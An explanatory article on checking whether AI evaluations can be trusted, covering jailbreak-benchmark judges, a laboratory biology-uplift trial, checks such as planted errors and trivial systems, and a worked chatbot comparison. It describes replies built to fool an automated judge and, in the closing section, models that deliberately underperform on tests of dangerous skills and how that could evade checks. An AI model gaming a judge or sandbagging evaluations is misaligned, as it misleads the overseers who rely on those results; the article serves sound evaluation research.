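Allowing many attempts also multiplies the judge's false alarms. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, a perfectly safe model will appear to fail on 63% of goals after a hundred attempts at each. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) tested Llama 2 on 50 harmful requests, repeating each one 100 times. A judge that only checked for refusal phrases counted a success on every request. A language model with detailed instructions counted successes on 50% of requests, and an informal check by hand found about 42%. Some of the responses that the first judge counted as successes were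 incoherent.

Nguyen and colleagues also tried eight attack methods on three small open models, again with 50 requests. The results for two of the methods show that whether a test can tell models apart depends on both the attack and the judge.

| Attack and judge | Llama 2 | Qwen3 | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| First method, refusal phrases | 92% | 96% | 100% |
| First method, language-model judge | 2% | 0% | 6% |
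| Second method, language-model judge | 22% | 36% | 100% |

The first method gives the three models similar scores under either judge, near the maximum with one and near the minimum with the other. In 31 of Vicuna's 50 selected responses, the model only restated the request, without refusing or helping. The second method clearly separates Vicuna from the other two models.

These are single runs, and nobody has validated the language-model judge for this task. The judge also took part in the second attack, so it wasn't independent. The choice of judge changed the ranking of the attack methods far more than the ranking of the models. Averaged over all eight methods, Vicuna was the easiest model to break under every judge in the study, so a ranking based on several attacks may still be reliable with a poor judge when one model is much weaker than the rest.

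### A trial that few participants finished

Some safety tests measure whether a model would make a person more capable of doing something dangerous. They compare people who have the model's help with people who don't. A floor effect can hide a difference between these groups, just as it can between models.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and leading language models. The participants had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The main outcome was whether they completed a sequence of three tasks.

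| Share completing the sequence | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Assumed when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by experts and skilled forecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Observed | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Only four people with AI and five without it finished. The trial would have had about 90% power if its planning assumptions had been right. Hong and colleagues estimate that, with so few people finishing, it had 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success and 73% power to detect a tripling. The 95% interval for the ratio of completion rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI help cutting the completion rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

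Measures with more room to vary suggest a modest benefit from AI help. On the one task in the sequence that most participants completed, 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the other group succeeded (p = 0.059). When the researchers divided the work into 22 smaller steps, the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. Their statistical model gave an 81–96% probability, depending on the task, that AI help improved progress. These analyses of progress were exploratory, so they are weaker evidence than a planned main outcome would be.

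The floor explains only part of the result, because the benefit was limited even where participants had room to do better. Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks and estimate that AI help multiplied success on a typical task by about 1.4, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Their trial therefore gives some reason to doubt that the models of mid-2025 had a very large effect, but not to conclude that they had none. It provides little evidence about the much stronger models of late 2026.

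Tests on written or computer-based work have found larger effects. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), access to language models raised novices' accuracy from about 5% to over 17%. The unassisted group scored about as low as in the laboratory trial, but the effect was large enough to detect. The UK AI Security Institute found that non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible experimental plan. The laboratory trial may have missed a real benefit, or AI may help more with writing a plan than with carrying it out. Finding out which is true would require a laboratory trial with easier tasks, more time or a planned measure of partial progress.

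### Finding failures instead of ranking models

Many red teams would reply that they aren't trying to rank models. Chouldechova and colleagues accept this and exempt red teaming that serves as an "existence proof", meaning it produces examples of unwanted behaviour or reveals problems nobody had thought of. One reproducible failure shows that a weakness exists, and a developer can start fixing it without knowing how often the failure occurs. Kaur likewise notes that a reproduced failure shows what a model can do, and that clean results can't rule out such behaviour.

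An attacker who breaks every model is ideal for finding weaknesses, but useless for ranking the models by success rate. The UK AI Security Institute works with companies to find and fix weaknesses, and says its report is meant to show trends, not to compare particular models or developers.

The reply doesn't apply when a company presents a falling attack success rate as evidence that a model is safer, or a test that found no failures as evidence that it is safe. Practices that help a team find failures can also make comparisons between models unreliable. A team may sensibly stop at the first serious failure, change its approach for each model and spend the most time on the newest product. If someone later turns the team's notes into success rates, the differences between models will partly reflect how the team tested each one.

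## How to check an evaluation before trusting its results

An evaluator can run the test on models and answers of known quality to find many of the faults described so far. The table lists seven checks in the order a team would run them.

| Check | What goes in | Warning sign | Fault it can find |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Set the smallest difference that matters | That difference, the number of items and the expected noise | Less than 80% power | Too few items |
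| 2. Run models known to differ | Two sizes of one model family, or one model with and without a restriction | Similar scores, or the weaker model ahead | A loss anywhere between ability and score |
| 3. Run a trivial system and a random guesser | Empty, constant or random answers | Scores close to those of real models | Guessable answers or faulty scoring |
| 4. Compare a model with itself | Two sets of answers from one model | Significant differences in well over 5% of comparisons | Understated noise |
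| 5. Plant errors | Good answers, damaged copies and harmless rewrites | The judge misses the damage or penalises the rewrites | An unskilled or biased judge |
| 6. Inspect the items | Every model's result on every item | Few items separate any models, or weak models lead on many | Ceilings, floors and wrong answer keys |
| 7. Vary length, budget and difficulty | The same models under several conditions | The gap opens under some of them | Easy or short tasks, tight limits |

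The first check needs only the power calculation from the section on sample size. Wang offers a shortcut for when both models answer the same items, since the standard error of the gap between their scores is then usually close to the standard error of one model's score. With 500 items and scores near 50%, that is about 2.2 points, so the test has 80% power only for gaps of about 6 points or more. A team that cares about a two-point gap should change the design before running the evaluation.

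### Models known to differ

In a known-groups check, the evaluator runs the evaluation on models already ranked using other evidence. Evaluators often choose different sizes of one model family because their developers trained them in similar ways. *Benchmark^2* used 11 models from four families to test 15 benchmarks, and counted how often a larger model failed an item that a smaller model from the same family passed. By the paper's formula, this happened in about 12% of comparisons on SIQA, a social reasoning test, and about 1% on ARC, a set of science questions.

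ARC's low figure does not by itself make it a good test, because ARC also had the lowest discriminability score of the 15. There would be no reversals if every model passed every item, so a good test also needs the larger models to score clearly higher.

Versions of one model saved during training can also serve as known groups. Hofmann and colleagues assumed that a model usually improves as training continues, and measured how closely scores followed the order in which the versions were saved.

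A third option is to weaken a model deliberately. *Quality Metrics for LLM-Generated Asset Administration Shells* (2026), which concerns digital descriptions of industrial equipment, used smaller models, more random word choice and damaged prompts, some with up to 10% of their characters changed, to produce worse output. The models often inferred the task anyway, so an evaluator should confirm by some other measure that the weakened model really is worse.

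### Signal and noise

*Signal and Noise* (Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues, 2025) expresses the comparison of known models as a ratio of signal to noise. Signal is the gap between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models, divided by the group's average score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few saved versions, divided by the average of those scores.

They tested whether the ratio of signal to noise predicts good decisions. Using models trained on 25 different collections of text, they compared the collections in pairs and checked how often the one that produced the better small model also produced the better model with a billion parameters. Signal alone and noise alone predicted this poorly, but their ratio explained about 63% of the variation between benchmarks.

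The researchers also used the ratio to improve benchmarks. Using only the 16 MMLU subjects with the highest ratios raised the share of correct decisions by 2.6 percentage points compared with using the whole benchmark. A change of scoring had a much larger effect on Minerva MATH, a set of mathematics problems that small models almost always fail. When the researchers measured the probability each model assigned to the correct answer, instead of whether it produced that answer, the ratio rose from about 2 to almost 90, and the share of correct decisions rose from 51%, close to a coin toss, to 90%.

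The study checked only whether results held for larger models on the same benchmark, so a high ratio doesn't show that the benchmark measures the right ability.

The ratio is only a weak guide to faulty items. Of the 20 MMLU subjects with errors in at least 5% of their items, ten were among the 20 with the lowest ratios. MMLU has 57 subjects, so about seven would fall there by chance.

### Trivial systems and random guessers

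An evaluation should give a failing score to a system that does nothing. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) found in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent returning empty responses scored 38% on the airline tasks of τ-bench, a customer-service benchmark, which was higher than the score of an agent built on GPT-4o. Some tasks were deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring counted doing nothing as a correct refusal. On SWE-Lancer, a programming benchmark, an agent could score 100% without completing any task.

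Zhu and colleagues also recommend the opposite check, which is to run a program that carries out the correct solution to every task. If the program fails a task, that task or its scoring is broken. They also suggest looking for odd patterns in the results. If agents always fail easy tasks, those tasks may be impossible, and if agents succeed only on hard tasks, they may have found a shortcut.

A random guesser's score shows where an evaluation's scale starts. *MTEB-BR* (Stekel, 2026) tested 93 embedding models, which turn text into lists of numbers for searching and sorting, on 22 tasks in Brazilian Portuguese. Random numbers scored 0.18 on average, the weakest real model scored 0.248 and the best scored 0.682, so a reader who assumed the scale started at zero would overrate the weakest model.

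Testing an evaluation with a simple trivial system can miss a weakness that a system designed to exploit it would expose. *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks* (Zheng, Pang and colleagues, 2024) tested "null models", which give the same reply to every prompt. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a benchmark with a GPT-4 judge, replies that only praised themselves won less than 1% of comparisons. A reply designed to confuse the judge won 86.5% after adjustment for length, compared with 57.5% for the best verified real model. The simple test is enough when comparing ordinary models, but a public leaderboard that people have reasons to cheat on needs a test with replies designed to fool the judge.

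### One model against itself

An evaluator can check a significance test by comparing two sets of answers from one model as if they came from two models. At the 5% level, a sound test should find a significant difference about 5% of the time. One comparison is too few to check this rate. In 100 independent comparisons, 11 or more significant results would occur by chance only about 1% of the time, so a count that high would suggest that the evaluator has underestimated the noise.

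Wang ran a related check on copies of a model trained from different random starting points. Natural Questions separated the copies more often than expected by chance, and HellaSwag less often. Some starting points can produce a copy that really is weaker, so the excess on Natural Questions doesn't prove that the test is faulty.

When a judge compares pairs of answers, the evaluator should show each pair in both orders to check whether the order changes the judge's choice. If the judge usually chooses the first answer, random ordering keeps this bias from favouring either model, but the added noise still shrinks the measured gap between them.

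### Planted errors

Planting errors in answers tests the judge separately from the models it grades. In *Finding Blind Spots in Evaluator LLMs with Interpretable Checklists*, Doddapaneni, Khan and colleagues (2024) made 2,400 altered answers, most of them with a deliberate fault such as a wrong number, a missing fact or a calculation error. On average, five model judges missed the drop in quality in more than half of the cases. Sometimes a judge described the error in its explanation but left the score unchanged. A more knowledgeable judge might not help in those cases, because the judge had already found the error.

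Newer judges also miss errors. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) edited 16 records of AI agents' actions so that each broke a rule. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick each caught 14 of them, and Claude Opus 4.5 caught 11. The sample is too small to rank the judges.

A test that plants errors in answers also needs harmless changes as a control, because a judge that marks down every altered answer would catch all the errors. Dev and colleagues added blank lines and extra spaces to student essays and to responses to harmful requests, and these additions changed verdicts more than paraphrasing did. To test whether judges prefer longer answers, *BabelJudge* (2026) repeats some of an answer's sentences, which makes the answer longer and worse.

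Adding increasingly severe errors to an answer can show whether a judge gives similar scores to answers of different quality. For *Can We Trust the Judges?*, Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues (2026) made five versions of each of 100 answers, each version with more errors than the last. In one answer, they first changed the date of the Declaration of Independence from July 4 to August 5, 1776, and in a later version changed the year to 1781. The rank correlation between how much an answer was damaged and how far its score fell was 0.70 to 0.86 for six model judges, and 0.94 to 0.96 for methods that split an answer into separate claims and check each against a reference.

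One of these methods gave scores that fell steadily from 1 to about 0.2, matching the share of facts left intact. Prometheus 2, a model trained specifically to grade, gave scores that changed much less. A judge like that could give a good model and a poor one similar average scores.

The planted errors need checking too. *Eval-Pair Matrix* (2026) accepts a change only if it would alter the correct answer. Gharsallah and colleagues admit that some of their changes left the main fact untouched, and people had to revise 14 of the 16 rule-breaking records that Dev and colleagues used. Even good planted errors may be easier to spot than the mistakes strong models make, so the detection rate probably overstates the judge's accuracy.

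### Items and conditions

The sixth check uses the counts and item-rest correlations described in the section on test theory. Stekel, for example, left out a task on which every model scored a perfect 1.000. The task's clusters covered separate news events that shared no vocabulary, so any model could tell them apart.

Wang cautions that when models often give different answers to the same question, results from a few items can't reliably show which items are causing the problem. Collecting several answers per item makes the diagnosis more reliable.

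An evaluator choosing between public benchmarks can start with published quality scores. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) rates 158 benchmarks on how well they separate models, how much room they leave for improvement and how widely developers of capable models use them. Popularity is a poor guide to the other two. According to *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases*, RealToxicityPrompts could no longer distinguish several versions of GPT by 2023 but was still widely used after 2024. A combined score can also hide how well a benchmark separates models. *Benchmark^2* gives MATH-500 and a set of AMC competition problems the same overall score, 0.55, although their discriminability scores are 0.16 and 0.36.

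For the last check, the evaluator reruns a sample with longer tasks, larger budgets or harder questions, changing one thing at a time. If a gap between the models appears, the original format failed to show it. If no gap appears under conditions that do separate two models known to differ in ability, there is stronger evidence that the models being tested are equally capable.

### A chat comparison from start to finish

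Suppose a company is considering replacing its chatbot with a more expensive model. It collects 150 prompts from its users, including 120 everyday requests and 30 specialist questions. For each prompt, an AI judge picks the better of the two models' answers. The new model wins 78 comparisons, or 52%, with a 95% interval of 44% to 60%. A manager concludes that the models are equally good.

The team then runs the checks.

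1. **Smallest difference.** The new model would be worth its price if it won 60% of comparisons. The test had about 69% power to detect that, which is a little low.
2. **Known groups.** The team runs two sizes of another model family. On specialist questions with checkable answers, the larger model scores 85% and the smaller 45%. In the chat comparison, the larger model wins only 81 of 150, or 54%. The format has hidden a large difference.
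3. **Trivial system.** A constant polite reply wins 2 of 150 comparisons against the current chatbot, so the judge isn't rewarding politeness alone.
4. **Same model.** Two sets of answers from the current chatbot split 76 to 74. But when the team swaps the order of the answers in the original comparison, the judge reverses 74 of its 150 verdicts. Either the answers are about equally good or the judge can't tell them apart.
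5. **Planted errors.** The team puts one serious error into each of 100 good everyday answers and 100 good specialist answers. The judge prefers the undamaged version 96 times out of 100 for everyday answers and 60 times out of 100 for specialist ones.
6. **Items.** The new model won 61 of the 120 everyday comparisons and 17 of the 30 specialist ones. The specialist result has a margin of about 18 points either way.
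7. **Difficulty.** On 150 new specialist questions, with the same judge, the larger model of the known pair wins 88 comparisons, or 59%. The gap has opened slightly.

The fifth check shows that the fault lies in the judge's handling of specialist questions, where it is only slightly more accurate than chance. The judge is good at assessing everyday answers, so its inconsistent verdicts there probably mean that the two models are about equal.

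Experts write a reference answer for each specialist question. With these references, the judge picks the undamaged answer 90 times out of 100. Before paying for a new test, the team calculates what each change would achieve if the new model gave a better answer to 80% of specialist questions and an equally good answer to the rest.

| Design | Expected win rate | Prompts needed for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
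| Original | 51.2% | 13,600 |
| Same mix of prompts, reference answers | 54.8% | 850 |
| Specialist questions only, original judge | 56% | 540 |
| Specialist questions and reference answers | 74% | 34 |

With only one of these changes, a 150-prompt test would probably still have missed the difference. The team makes both and uses 150 specialist questions. The larger model of the known pair now wins 85% of comparisons, so the new format can tell them apart. The company's new model wins 108 of 150 comparisons, or 72%, with an interval of 65% to 79%.

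That figure applies only to specialist questions. If these make up a fifth of the company's traffic and the models tie on everything else, the new model's overall win rate would be about 54%, below the 60% the company wanted. The company could sensibly send only the specialist questions to the new model.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | What doesn't work |
|---|---|---|---|
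| All models score near the maximum | Ceiling effect | Harder items | More items of the same difficulty |
| All models score near zero or chance | Floor effect | Easier items or partial credit | Ranking models by a few lucky successes |
| The interval includes both zero and an important difference | Too few items | More items, the same ones for both models | Calling the models equal |
| A known pair ties and the judge misses planted errors | Unskilled judge | Reference answers or expert judges | Relying on more votes from the same judge |
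| The judge prefers padded or polished answers | Biased judge | A different judge, or correction with expert labels | Adding votes, which makes the wrong ranking look certain |
| A trivial system scores well | Faulty scoring or guessable answers | Repair the scoring or change the answer format | Subtracting the trivial system's score from every model's |
| A model differs from itself too often | Related items or uncounted noise | Group related items and repeat the answers | Setting the temperature to zero, which only hides the noise |
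| Weaker models lead on many items | Wrong answer keys or a different skill | Review by people who know the subject | Deleting the items automatically |
| The gap grows with task length or budget | Short tasks or tight limits | A range of lengths and budgets | More short tasks, if the difficulty lies in later steps |
| Models tie overall but lead on different topics | Opposite strengths cancel | Separate results by topic | Pooling more votes |

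### Where the checks can mislead

Two models known to differ in the target ability may also differ in other ways. The larger model may write longer answers, for example, and a judge that favors longer answers would then pass the check. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (Kearns, 2025) shows how hard it is to separate size from ability. When researchers use standard statistical methods to extract "capabilities" from benchmark scores, those capabilities often just track the number of parameters.

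Using several pairs of models reduces this risk. The models in one pair should differ in the target ability but have a similar style, such as a model with and without further training in the subject. The models in another pair should have the same ability but different styles, and the evaluation should show them as tied.

An evaluation that separates models far apart in the ranking may not separate those close together. Stekel's benchmark distinguished 78.7% of all 4,278 pairs of models, but only about 3% of adjacent pairs. A typical pair among the top six differed by about 0.005 on average, while results on individual tasks varied by about 0.05. Stekel estimates that ordering neighbouring models at the top would take hundreds of tasks.

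The two models used to check an evaluation should have a known difference in ability, about as large as the smallest difference that matters. If no such pair exists, an evaluator can make one by mixing answers. Suppose a strong model scores 80% and a weak one 40%. Replacing a random tenth of the strong model's answers with the weak model's lowers the expected score to 76%. The evaluator can then see whether the test detects the four-point gap between the original answers and the mixed ones.

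Choosing items because they separate strong models from weak ones can narrow what a test measures. *Benchmark^2* kept about 35% of its items, favoring those on which larger models beat smaller ones from the same family. On the kept items, Qwen3-32B's average score rose from 69% to 92%, while the much smaller Qwen2.5-1.5B's fell from 33% to 19%. The ranking of models stayed close to the original, though less so for benchmarks of knowledge and understanding than for mathematics.

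The selection rule itself produces some of the wider spread. If some of the discarded items were sound, removing them also makes model size look like a better guide to ability than it is. In safety tests, an item that every current model passes may be worth keeping because a future model could fail it.

Stekel acknowledges that his discrimination figures are too high because he used discrimination to choose which tasks to keep. The last round of cuts barely changed the ranking (the correlation between before and after was 0.99). The surest safeguard is to choose tasks using one set of models and measure the tasks' discrimination on another.

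Most of these checks can miss a model that underperforms on purpose. Such a model might recognise tests of dangerous skills and answer some of their questions wrongly. The known pair will still get different scores if those two models answer normally. The judge will pass the planted-error check and will correctly mark the deliberate errors as wrong. The model may even give consistent results across repeated runs, if it always fails the same questions.

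Checking which questions a model got wrong may reveal that it is deliberately underperforming, if it fails easy questions but solves hard ones. A model that fails the hardest questions first, however, would look just like a weaker model. Further training on a sample of correct answers may bring out the hidden ability. If the score jumps after training too brief to teach the skill, the first score was too low, but an unchanged score doesn't prove that the first one showed the model's full ability.
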